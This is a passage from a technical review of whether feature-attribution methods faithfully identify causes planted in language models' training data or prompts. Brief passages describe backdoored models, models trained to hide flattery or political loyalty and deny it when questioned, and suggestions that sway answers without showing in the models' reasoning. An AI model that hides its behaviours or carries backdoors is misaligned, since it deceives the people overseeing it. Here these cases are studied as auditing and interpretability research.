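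Some of the poor results may come from how models react to missing words. In a variant of the test, Huang and Chan kept the attention weights from the original text, so that zeroing a word removed its content without redirecting attention. With Llama 8B, only ReAGent still scored below random on comprehensiveness.

Most methods beat random only when $\pi$ was above about one half. For sufficiency, the test had to keep more than half of the words before it mattered which words it kept. Users of heat maps mostly look at the few strongest words, where this test found no advantage. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need more context to do the task or the methods rank the top words incorrectly. The test may also contribute, because it removes words at random and can leave the top-scoring one in place. The gradient methods did far better than random in *Jacobian Scopes*, where the test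 always removed the top tokens. The corrected measures still set embeddings to zero, so the out-of-distribution objection applies to them too.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could check removal tests against known causes. They would plant a cause in a model's training data or prompt, confirm that it determines the output, and rank attribution methods by how well they find it. They would then rank the same methods on the same model with a removal test. If the two rankings agreed across many models and kinds of cause, researchers could reasonably use a removal test when the cause is unknown. Zhou and Shah's competitive results in tests with known answers are some evidence that the rankings would agree, but they come from one method. Madsen and colleagues warned in 2021 that a model may behave differently on texts with a planted cause, so the agreement would have to hold for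 causes that resemble those in ordinary text.

The ranking should also stay the same whether the experimenters delete words, mask them or replace them with fluent text. For the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the ranking changed, and a researcher who had tried only one of these methods could not have noticed.

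## Do attributions find causes planted during training?

Researchers can test whether attributions are faithful by planting a known cause of a model's output. They usually edit the training data so that a chosen word decides the label, train a classifier on the altered data, and check that it labels new texts according to that word. A faithful attribution method should then rank the word first. Randomization tests show only whether scores depend on what a model has learned, but this test also shows whether they point to the right words.

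Human annotation can't provide the same answer, because a classifier may not rely on the words that people would mark. As Sarpong and Commey point out, a planted and verified shortcut gives ground truth about what the model relies on. (A shortcut is a rule that works in the training data but not in general.)

### Planted words in BERT and a recurrent network

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol for text. They used film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, whole film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of which were toxic. They planted three kinds of shortcut in each dataset. In the single-token shortcut, an invented token such as #0 or #1 gives the label. In the token-in-context shortcut, #0 and #1 count only if another invented token also appears in the text. In the ordered-pair shortcut,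 #0 and #1 both appear, and the one that comes first gives the label. Real classifiers learn similar rules. For example, some trained on film reviews rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means little on its own.

To plant a shortcut, they copied random texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and labelled each copy according to the shortcut, regardless of its content. These copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not rely on that token alone.

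Bastings and colleagues first checked the models on texts that all contained a shortcut. Models trained with the shortcuts were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on the original data were right only 50 per cent of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. A positive review might stay positive without its shortcut, so a low score for the shortcut could be correct. To check for this, they repeated the attribution test with shortcuts that always contradicted the text, and the results were very similar.

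Their main measure is precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method places at the top of its ranking. If a shortcut has two tokens and only one is in the method's top two, precision is 0.5. Each cell below gives precision for the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts, in that order. Integrated gradients starts from mask tokens for BERT and from zero vectors for the recurrent network.

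| Model and method | Review sentences | Whole reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, input times gradient | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
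| Recurrent, gradient norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Recurrent, input times gradient | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| Recurrent, integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Recurrent, LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

Random scores had a precision of 0.1 or less. For BERT, the gradient norm found the shortcuts almost perfectly, although researchers sometimes consider it unsuitable because it has no sign. For the recurrent network, the gradient norm usually found only one token of a pair. Input times gradient was often the best method for that network, although it was the weakest of these methods for BERT. Success on single tokens did not reliably predict success on pairs. In the recurrent network, input times gradient found every single-token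 shortcut, but its precision was only 0.35 for a token in context in whole reviews.

Precision understates how hard the missing token can be to find. For BERT on whole reviews with a token in context, a reader would have to go down an average of 2 places in the gradient norm's ranking to find both tokens, compared with 97 for LIME and 109 for integrated gradients. Each setting had only one trained model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

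### How small choices change the ranking

For BERT, how the gradient's entries were combined into one score mattered more than the choice between gradients and removals. Summing absolute values worked as well as taking the Euclidean length, but averaging the signed entries reduced precision from 0.87–1 to 0.34–0.46. According to Bastings and colleagues, another team had used this average and found single-token shortcuts only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

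BERT's design may explain why the signed average and input times gradient both do badly. Before the first attention layer, BERT normalises each token's embedding by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Adding the same number to every entry, or multiplying every entry by the same positive number, therefore leaves the output unchanged. If $x$ is the embedding before this step and $g$ the gradient there, it follows that

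$$\sum_k g_k = 0, \qquad \sum_k g_k\,x_k = 0.$$

The signed average and input times gradient would then be zero for every token, apart from rounding errors, however large the gradient was. This would also explain why integrated gradients from a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as input times gradient in all nine BERT settings. Shrinking an embedding towards zero doesn't change what the later layers receive, so the model's output barely changes along the path. Llama and similar models also pass the unnormalised embedding to later layers, so input times gradient doesn't necessarily fail for them.

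The best baseline for finding one planted cause could be the worst for another. For a single token in review sentences, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.29 with zero vectors as the baseline, 0.71 with mask tokens and 0.79 with padding tokens. For an ordered pair in the same sentences, the figures were 0.31, 0.71 and 0.14. Using ten times as many points along the path made little difference. Precision also depended on the target. For single tokens in Wikipedia comments, with the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit reduced it from 0.70 to 0.28.

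LIME's precision depended on how it removed words. When the planted cause was a token in context in review sentences, precision was 0.88 if LIME replaced words with BERT's unknown-word token and 0.62 if it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the unknown-word token appeared in BERT's training on the task and the mask token did not. This fits the out-of-distribution objection to removal tests, but here the cause was known, so they could see which replacement worked better.

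### Making sure the model needs the planted feature

A planted word that predicts the label perfectly may still go unused if the rest of the text predicts it too. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, rule this out by first making the original labels unreliable. In a task with two labels, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a feature that matches the new label. A model that ignores the planted feature can expect an accuracy of at most

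$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, nothing in the original text helps predict the label, so a model that scores 97 per cent on a large test set must be using what the experimenters planted.

They also point out that a model can use the absence of a feature. If only positive examples have a watermark in the corner, a model can classify an image as negative because the corner is empty, and an attribution to the empty corner is correct. They therefore count every place where a planted feature could have appeared.

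In their most extensive experiments, they trained 100 image classifiers on photographs of birds, assigning labels at random and planting blurring, a watermark or another visual change. In the 70 per cent of models with over 95 per cent accuracy, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen in the altered area. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69 per cent of its attribution in the altered area when that area covered 40 per cent of the image. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. In GPT-2, Xie and Al-Moubayed likewise found inserted sentiment words easier to trace than deleted ones.

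Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights in a recurrent network. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network learned to predict the labels with over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words but received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, and their average share over 11 training runs was 10.3 per cent.

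In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the articles in the other half were random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 per cent of the attention on average and the random ones 12.6 per cent. The shares also varied widely between training runs, even though every model was highly accurate. These results are strong evidence against reading attention weights as attributions in such networks. One likely reason is that the networks mix information from neighbouring words, which also complicated Jain and Wallace's results, so attention can go to words near an article instead of the article itself. The text experiments did not include gradients, LIME or SHAP.

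Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some of the words and classify the text from those words alone. In the simple version, these models nearly always selected the articles. In the harder version, they sometimes selected useless articles and left out informative ones, which could mislead a reader about what mattered. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a dry run before applying an attribution method to a real model. In the dry run, developers train a model that has to use a known feature and check that the method finds it. Bastings and colleagues' results differed between BERT and the recurrent network, which suggests that the dry run should use the same kind of model as the real one.

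### False alarms and unknown causes

A method can also highlight a feature that the model ignores. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested for such false alarms, but only with images. They trained some models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to ignore all of these. They counted a model as reliant if adding the feature switched its prediction to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

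To compare heat maps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. These are their results for integrated gradients and the tag:

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model, and an ideal map that shows only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model, and the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
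| Reliant and normal models, on images without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

For dog breeds, the maps highlighted the tag almost as clearly when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. An engineer who saw such a map could spend days trying to fix a fault that didn't exist. Some of these maps may be accurate, because a tag can affect a model's output without changing its prediction, but the engineer needs to know whether the tag determines the prediction.

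An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions could not reliably reveal the fault in this case. Their results are less clear, because a similarity of 0.35 is weak on their own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. But that difference is of little use to someone who has only the faulty model.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted feature, the median answer was 4 without explanations. With SmoothGrad heat maps it was 3, whether or not participants knew which features to look out for. Only one group tended to reject these classifiers, with a median of 2. People in that group knew about the possible features and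 saw a different kind of explanation, which scores concepts that a user has named in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of whether some explanations can detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to text. Text may be easier in one respect, because a heat map that highlights an odd word identifies the possible shortcut, while a highlighted patch of background in an image may not reveal that the problem is blur. But most people would see nothing odd about a highlighted actor's name in a film review.

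### Tracing actors' names through attention heads

The ActorCorr dataset from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* allows a test for false alarms in text. The researchers picked a "good" actor to appear in positive training reviews and a "bad" actor to appear in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify short extracts. Each name appeared in only about 72 training reviews, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Replacing the original name with the "bad" actor's still reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 per cent, and replacing it with the "good" actor's reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 per cent.

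They used a form of activation patching to find the parts of the network responsible for the shortcut. The first feedforward block seemed to retrieve information about the name, and a few attention heads in late layers then copied label information from the name's position to the last position. Copying the activations along this route from a review with the "bad" actor into one with a random name reproduced 57 per cent of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69 per cent on negative ones.

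Head-based token attribution (HTA) turns this finding into a score. Let $H$ be the set of heads whose output clearly favours one of the two labels, $T$ the last position and $\alpha_{Ti}$ the attention weight from there to token $i$. Then

$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{(l,h)\in H} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{Ti}\,\Delta\ell\big(x^{(l)}_i W^{(l,h)}\big),$$

where $x^{(l)}_i$ is the running vector at position $i$ before layer $l$, the matrix $W^{(l,h)}$ gives what the head would copy from it, and $\Delta\ell$ is the resulting difference between the two labels' logits. A token scores highly if a head attends to it and what the head copies favours one label. Calculating the scores takes one forward pass and no gradients, while LIME used 3,000 forward passes in this study.

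The researchers put either the "bad" actor's name or a random name in 1,000 positive reviews, then tested whether the size of the name's score distinguished the two. A method that gives every name a high score would fail this test. HTA and LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients at every shortcut frequency tested. The two methods ranked the names about equally well, but HTA left a wider gap between the two groups' scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold without knowing which name each review contains.

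Misleading names lowered accuracy by 30 points on average. Switching off the heads that HTA had identified reduced this loss to 6 points, with almost no effect on reviews with their original actors. This is direct evidence that these heads carried the shortcut. However, the study's comparison of methods favours HTA, because the researchers designed HTA after examining how GPT-2 handles this kind of shortcut. They also warn that HTA scores positions in late layers, where a vector can contain information from earlier words. If a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, HTA may highlight the full stop.

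### Larger generative models

For larger generative models, much of the recent evidence concerns internal latents instead of words. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with a backdoor, a planted trigger that makes them continue a prompt in French. It scores latents by gradient attribution, then ablates and steers them. In layer 31 of an 8-billion-parameter model, three latents were among the 20 highest-scoring on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of prompts. The paper uses this case to show that attribution and intervention need separate treatment, because a latent in a late layer can help produce the French words, and so score highly, even though changing it does not control the backdoor.

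Attributing a model's output to individual words can identify a planted trigger only if the trigger is a word. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients concentrated on a planted trigger word, but when the trigger was the input's length, they marked only the region around the length limit.

### How realistic are planted shortcuts?

An invented token that always decides the label is easy for attribution methods to find. Natural shortcuts are usually ordinary words that slightly raise the probability of a label, alongside many other clues. The actors' names are closer to natural shortcuts. Even when each name appeared in only 0.1 per cent of training reviews, and a fifth of those reviews had the opposite label, misleading names reduced accuracy by 4 points. However, the comparison of attribution methods used names that always matched the label.

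Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) test ordinary words more directly in *GECOBench*. They wrote 1,610 sentences, each in male, female and non-binary versions, and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. A classifier that ignored the altered words would give all three versions the same label and be right a third of the time, but most of the trained BERT models were right more than 95 per cent of the time. Integrated gradients put a larger share of its attribution on the altered words than any other method, including the gradient norm, which had done best in Bastings and colleagues' test.

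The different measures may account for some of this. Bastings and colleagues looked only at the top of the ranking, while Wilming and colleagues measured the share of the total, and a gradient norm is rarely close to zero for any word. Wilming and colleagues also define the right answer as the words associated with the label in the data, whether or not the model uses them. By this standard, a table of correlations between words and labels, calculated without any model, beat every attribution method. An explanation of a model should not score below a method that doesn't use the model, so this benchmark is weak evidence about faithfulness.

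Other shortcuts have no single word to highlight. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted several of these, including synonyms of "honestly", mentions of countries rather than cities, and formal rather than casual style. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, reversing the association lowered BERT's F1 score by 0.31 when the shortcut was the word "honestly" and by 0.33 when it was the kind of place named, so the model seemed to rely on both about equally. But the average SHAP value towards a five-star rating was 1.58 for "honestly" and only 0.19 for the name of a country. The two SHAP values are not strictly comparable, because every review in the second case named either a country or a city, while "honestly" could be missing. Still, a user scanning a heat map would be much more likely to miss the country. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also learned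 some of these shortcuts, including style, which a score for each word can't describe.

A harder test would plant causes like these in large generative models: ordinary words that only sometimes match the outcome, features that matter only in combination, and properties such as tone or length. It would include control models without the planted cause, to count false alarms, and users would not know what to look for. Experimenters would also have to confirm that each model had learned its planted cause. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a preregistered check to 13 models from a public benchmark of planted behaviours, and only 7 passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

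For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator that did not know the behaviour could question each model and then make ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58 per cent with a tool that had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activations helped less. None of the tools scored input tokens, so the study does not show whether attribution would have helped.

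For classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) offers an alternative to attribution that does not need a heat map. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns, in structure as well as wording, that the classifier might exploit. For each pattern, it writes a small program that checks whether a text contains it. Another language model then edits texts to test whether the pattern affects the classifier's output. A planted-shortcut test that gave this search and an attribution method the same model and budget would show whether heat maps add anything.

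## Do attributions find causes planted in the prompt?

Experimenters can also plant a cause in the prompt, which requires no training and so works on models too large to retrain for every test. But this gives them less control than random training labels do. A prompt contains many other words that may slightly influence the output, and the model may be more likely to give one answer than another even without them.

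### A password in irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues compared their method, attention bias optimization, with seven others on a needle-in-a-haystack task. The prompt contains an instruction to answer briefly from a document, the document itself, and a final question about a password. The document is a long passage of unrelated text with one sentence inserted: "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'". The model cannot have learned this password in training, so a correct answer shows that it used the inserted sentence.

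The target was the answer token "Yin". Zhang and colleagues counted the instructions, the inserted sentence and the question as relevant, and all other tokens as distractors. Their measure is

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{total score of the relevant tokens}}{\text{total score of all tokens}}.$$

Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, with prompts of up to 4,000 tokens. Two other models received prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. The table gives hit ratios for some of the methods.

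| Method | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Input times gradient | 12.2% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 17.7% | 5.2% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
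| Attention bias optimization | 41.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 15.4% |

The hit ratio fell steeply once prompts were longer than about 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the older methods assigned more than 90 per cent of their total score to distractors. Zhang and colleagues consider this a systemic flaw that makes the methods misleading for long prompts, but by the same measure their own method also assigned about 85 per cent to distractors.

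However, much of this fall occurs simply because more distractors add more to the total score. Suppose a method gives each of 50 relevant tokens a score of 1 and each distractor a score of 0.05. With 500 distractors, the hit ratio is 50/75, or 67 per cent. With 4,000 distractors, it is 50/250, or 20 per cent. In both cases the method ranks every relevant token above every distractor, and a heat map would show the password equally clearly.

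Comparing the average relevant token's score with the average distractor's corrects for prompt length. This ratio can be calculated using the row for equal scores, which gives the relevant tokens' share of the prompt. For AT2 on Mistral, the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as much as the average distractor at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 times as much at 10,000. For attention bias optimization, the ratio rose from 11 to 25. By this measure, both methods separated the relevant text from the rest better in longer prompts. The gradient norm did badly at both lengths, with a ratio of about 1.5 at 1,000 tokens and 1.6 at 10,000. On Llama 2 at 4,000 tokens, input times gradient gave the average relevant token a slightly lower score than the average distractor.

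Averages don't show whether the password itself ranks near the top. Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments depends only on the ranking. They gave Qwen3 14B multiple-choice questions about long texts and deleted the lowest-scoring tokens first. With 90 per cent of the tokens deleted, the model answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly when the scores came from attention bias optimization, 56 per cent with AT2, 41 per cent with the gradient norm and 4 per cent with random deletions. The gradient norm therefore ranked tokens far better than chance on this task, even though its hit ratios in the password test were close to those of equal scores. This is a removal test on badly damaged text, so it has the usual weaknesses, but it suggests that the hit ratio understates how useful a ranking can be.

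*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the ranking directly, using needle tasks in which Qwen3 8B had to retrieve several inserted facts. It reports recall, the share of the inserted text that falls among the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens. The paper's attribution method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the context masked, then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the tokens. Like DeepLIFT, it passes finite differences back through the layers, and its scores satisfy completeness.

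DeltaTrace had higher recall of the planted evidence than FlashTrace, an earlier method, on all six needle tasks, by 6 to 24 percentage points. But on the three tasks that asked for several different keys, FlashTrace did better on a deletion test. With eight keys, DeltaTrace scored 0.43 and FlashTrace 0.35, where lower is better. This disagreement is some evidence against using deletion tests to choose a method when the cause is unknown, though it involves only two methods and one model.

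The hit ratio and recall both assume that the distractors don't matter. Zhang and colleagues write that this is true by construction, but the only check they describe is that the model's answer was correct. A correct answer confirms that the model used the inserted sentence, but not that the other text had no effect on the probability of "Yin". The distractors could well have affected it, because attention weights sum to 1, so attention to thousands of distractors leaves less for the password. Thousands of tiny but real effects can add up to a large share of the total score.

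Zhang and colleagues show a heat map for AT2 with high scores on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of", and they treat these scores as errors. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that such tokens can matter more than they appear to. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the preceding text from the internal vectors at a single token, and this worked best for articles, prepositions and punctuation. They also deleted such tokens from a benchmark that hides facts in long passages from books. Removing common function words and punctuation lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 39 to 31 per cent. When GPT-4o deleted only the ones it considered safe to remove, accuracy still fell to 36 per cent. Tokens were deleted from the facts as well as the distractors, so the result doesn't establish that distractors influence the answer, but it makes it unsafe to assume that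 they don't.

Another explanation is possible for AT2. Like HTA, it scores positions in late layers, where the vector at a full stop after the password may contain information about the password. Vectors at distractors before the password cannot, so comparing the scores of distractors before and after the inserted sentence would help separate real errors from this effect. A direct test of the assumption would be to swap in different distractors and measure how much the probability of "Yin" changes.

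### One decisive example

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) chose the examples so that only one shows which rule to follow. In one task, the prompt shows "aa" becoming "aaaa" and "hh" becoming "hhhh". The rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. A single example, "ttt" becoming "ttttt", rules out doubling. The model then has to complete "x", for which the correct answer is "xxx" rather than "xx".

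They built five tasks of this kind and a simpler one in which the model only had to look up a value given earlier. They fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the tasks, and analysed only correct answers. They scored each example by summing the scores a method gave its tokens. For leave-one-out, they instead removed the whole example by blocking attention to it. With ten examples, a random ranking would put the decisive one first 10 per cent of the time and in the top two 20 per cent.

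Leave-one-out generally did best. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually beat input times gradient, and integrated gradients did worst. Attention weights mostly failed. The comparison is slightly unfair to integrated gradients, because it was the only method based on gradients or removal for which Ye and colleagues did not use contrastive targets (the right answer against the answer under the other rule). No method did well on three of the tasks, which depended on features such as verb tense or the choice of article.

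Surprisingly, leave-one-out didn't always find the decisive example, even though the task is supposed to be unsolvable without it. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed the example and checked which rule Gemma 2 2B then followed.

| Two possible rules | Accuracy without the decisive example, if the first rule is right / if the second is right | How often leave-one-out ranked the example first |
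|---|---|---|
| Pick a letter by position, or pick the odd one out | 98% / 0.5% | 56% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% / 65.5% | 92% |
| The verb decides, or the object decides | 100% / 0% | 50% |
| The tense decides, or the article decides | 98% / 2% | 50% |
| An adjective decides, or title case decides | 68.5% / 31.5% | 51% |

In three of the tasks, the model almost always followed the first rule unless an example ruled it out. In the half of the questions where the first rule was right, the model gave the correct answer with or without the decisive example. Leave-one-out can be correct to give a low score to an example that didn't change the answer, although Ye and colleagues present this as a limitation of the method. A perfect method that ranked the decisive example first whenever the model needed it, and otherwise picked one of the ten examples at random, would rank it first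 about 55 per cent of the time on these three tasks. Leave-one-out did so 50 to 56 per cent of the time. This reasoning doesn't explain the result for title case, where the model's preference for the first rule was weaker.

The model therefore does not always rely on the logically decisive example to infer the rule. Experiments with shortcuts learned in training avoided this problem by checking that the model relied on the planted feature. A fairer version of this test would leave out questions that the model answers correctly without the decisive example. Until someone repeats the comparison that way, the poor results on the harder tasks are weak evidence against any method.

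Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, whereas asking the model which example had helped it most worked better on them, at least for two of the tasks. When the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, Gemma 2 2B's own answers got worse, but the gradient methods' accuracy held steady or improved, even though the chance of finding the decisive example in the top two by luck fell from 20 to 2 per cent. Longer prompts therefore did not make gradient methods less accurate here, which supports the view that much of the decline in the password test came from the hit ratio.

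### A suggestion that the model rarely mentions

A password is easy to find because the answer repeats it. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) planted a sentence closer to what a user might type. The prompts described a real person's ethical dilemma and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Half of them also contained the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

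Accuracy, measured against an online community's judgement, fell from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent for a version of Qwen3 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent for Gemma 4 E4B. Im and colleagues then searched 500 responses from each model for references to the suggestion and found 113 from the Qwen model and 4 from Gemma, though their keyword search may have missed some. Reading the models' reasoning would therefore usually not reveal the suggestion's effect.

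Since the experimenters already knew the cause, they wanted to find where in the text its influence appeared. They kept each response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion in the prompt. Next they trained a small network, the edit module, that adds a vector $z_j$ to the model's activation at each position $j$ in a middle layer:

$$h'_j = h_j + z_j.$$

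Im and colleagues trained the edits to make a model without the suggestion in its prompt produce the probabilities it would give with it, and the reverse. For the DeepSeek model, the edits closed 48 per cent of the gap between the two sets of probabilities. The researchers used integrated gradients, starting from no edits, to divide this improvement among the positions.

The scores therefore apply to learned edits to activations, not to input words. A high score at a line break means that changing the activation there helps to imitate the suggestion's effect, but not that the line break caused the answer or that deleting it would change anything.

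To check the scores, Im and colleagues removed one edit at a time and measured how much worse the imitation became. In each response, they tested the five positions with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for the DeepSeek model. These figures overstate how well the method works, because taking half the sample from the largest scores makes a correlation easier to find. The correlation was lower across all positions in a small set of responses, probably because most edits had very little effect. The size of the edit alone had correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so integrated gradients added some information, but less than their own correlations suggest. RelP, a relevance propagation method related to AttnLRP, had correlations of only 0.18 and 0.16.

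High scores clustered on whitespace, punctuation and words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author". For Gemma, 29.5 per cent of four-space indents were among the top 5 per cent of positions. These scores might have reflected how the edit module works rather than how the original model does, so Im and colleagues also used activation patching on the original model, copying activations at these positions between runs with and without the suggestion. Patching both the question and the filler tokens closed 16.2 per cent of the gap for Gemma and 19.3 per cent for the DeepSeek model. That was 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random positions. These tokens carry a considerable part of the influence, but more than 80 per cent of the gap remained.

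The effect on the wording was often subtle. For example, one author had complained about a flight delay in front of the attendants. When an edit at a single indent mimicked removing the suggestion, Gemma became more likely to write that the author had been treated "unfairly" and less likely to write "dismissed".

Bright spots on indents in a heat map of this response may be accurate, because the scores come from activations. Someone looking for the cause would probably dismiss them as noise, as Zhang and colleagues did with punctuation. The same spots would be harder to justify if the scores came from input embeddings, because an indent's embedding contains no information about the suggestion. We therefore need to know whether activations or embeddings were scored before we can say whether a score on a punctuation mark is an error.

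### Attribution within written reasoning

Ye and colleagues tried their letter-counting task on a version of Gemma 2 27B that writes out many reasoning steps before it answers. For the final answer, the gradient norm ranked the decisive example in the top two 38 per cent of the time, integrated gradients 23 per cent and leave-one-out 17 per cent. Chance is 20 per cent. More than 80 per cent of leave-one-out's total score went to the model's own reasoning. The reasoning may already state the result by the time the model writes its answer, so removing the example changes little.

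*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem in models that reason about images, where most of the final answer's attribution goes to the written steps and little to the picture they describe. One response is to trace the influence in stages, from the prompt to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer. This requires a way to score the steps.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed three such methods, with sentences as the input unit. The main one measures how a sentence changes the answers a model goes on to give. At sentence $S_i$, the model continues its reasoning 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. The researchers keep only the second group's continuations in which the replacement sentence $T_i$ means something different. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two distributions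 of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence, $A'$ the answer without it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical.

In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, which led it to the correct answer, 19. Continuations from that sentence were much more likely to be correct than those from before it. An older approach, in which the model is interrupted after each sentence and made to answer, did not show that sentence 13 mattered, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

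Across 20 solutions to 10 mathematics problems, sentences where the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important on average than calculations. The older approach ranked calculations higher. Both results can be right, since a plan may determine which calculation the model performs, and that calculation then produces the answer.

The second method identifies attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences and scores each sentence by the attention it gets from them. The third blocks all attention to a sentence and measures the change in the predicted tokens of each later sentence. Their average rank correlations with a resampling score for effects on later sentences were 0.22 and 0.20, respectively. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. They also acknowledge that blocking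 attention puts the model in an unfamiliar state. But these correlations are too low for one method to stand in for another, and without a planted cause we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposed AttriCoT, a method that needs less computation and keeps the written reasoning fixed. It applies leave-one-out to the sentences of the prompt and the reasoning, and measures the effect on the log-probability of each later sentence. Scoring all pairs takes only one run of the model per sentence. AttriCoT did better than Bogdan and colleagues' attention-blocking method on removal tests with four models, but the comparison favours AttriCoT because it is itself a removal method.

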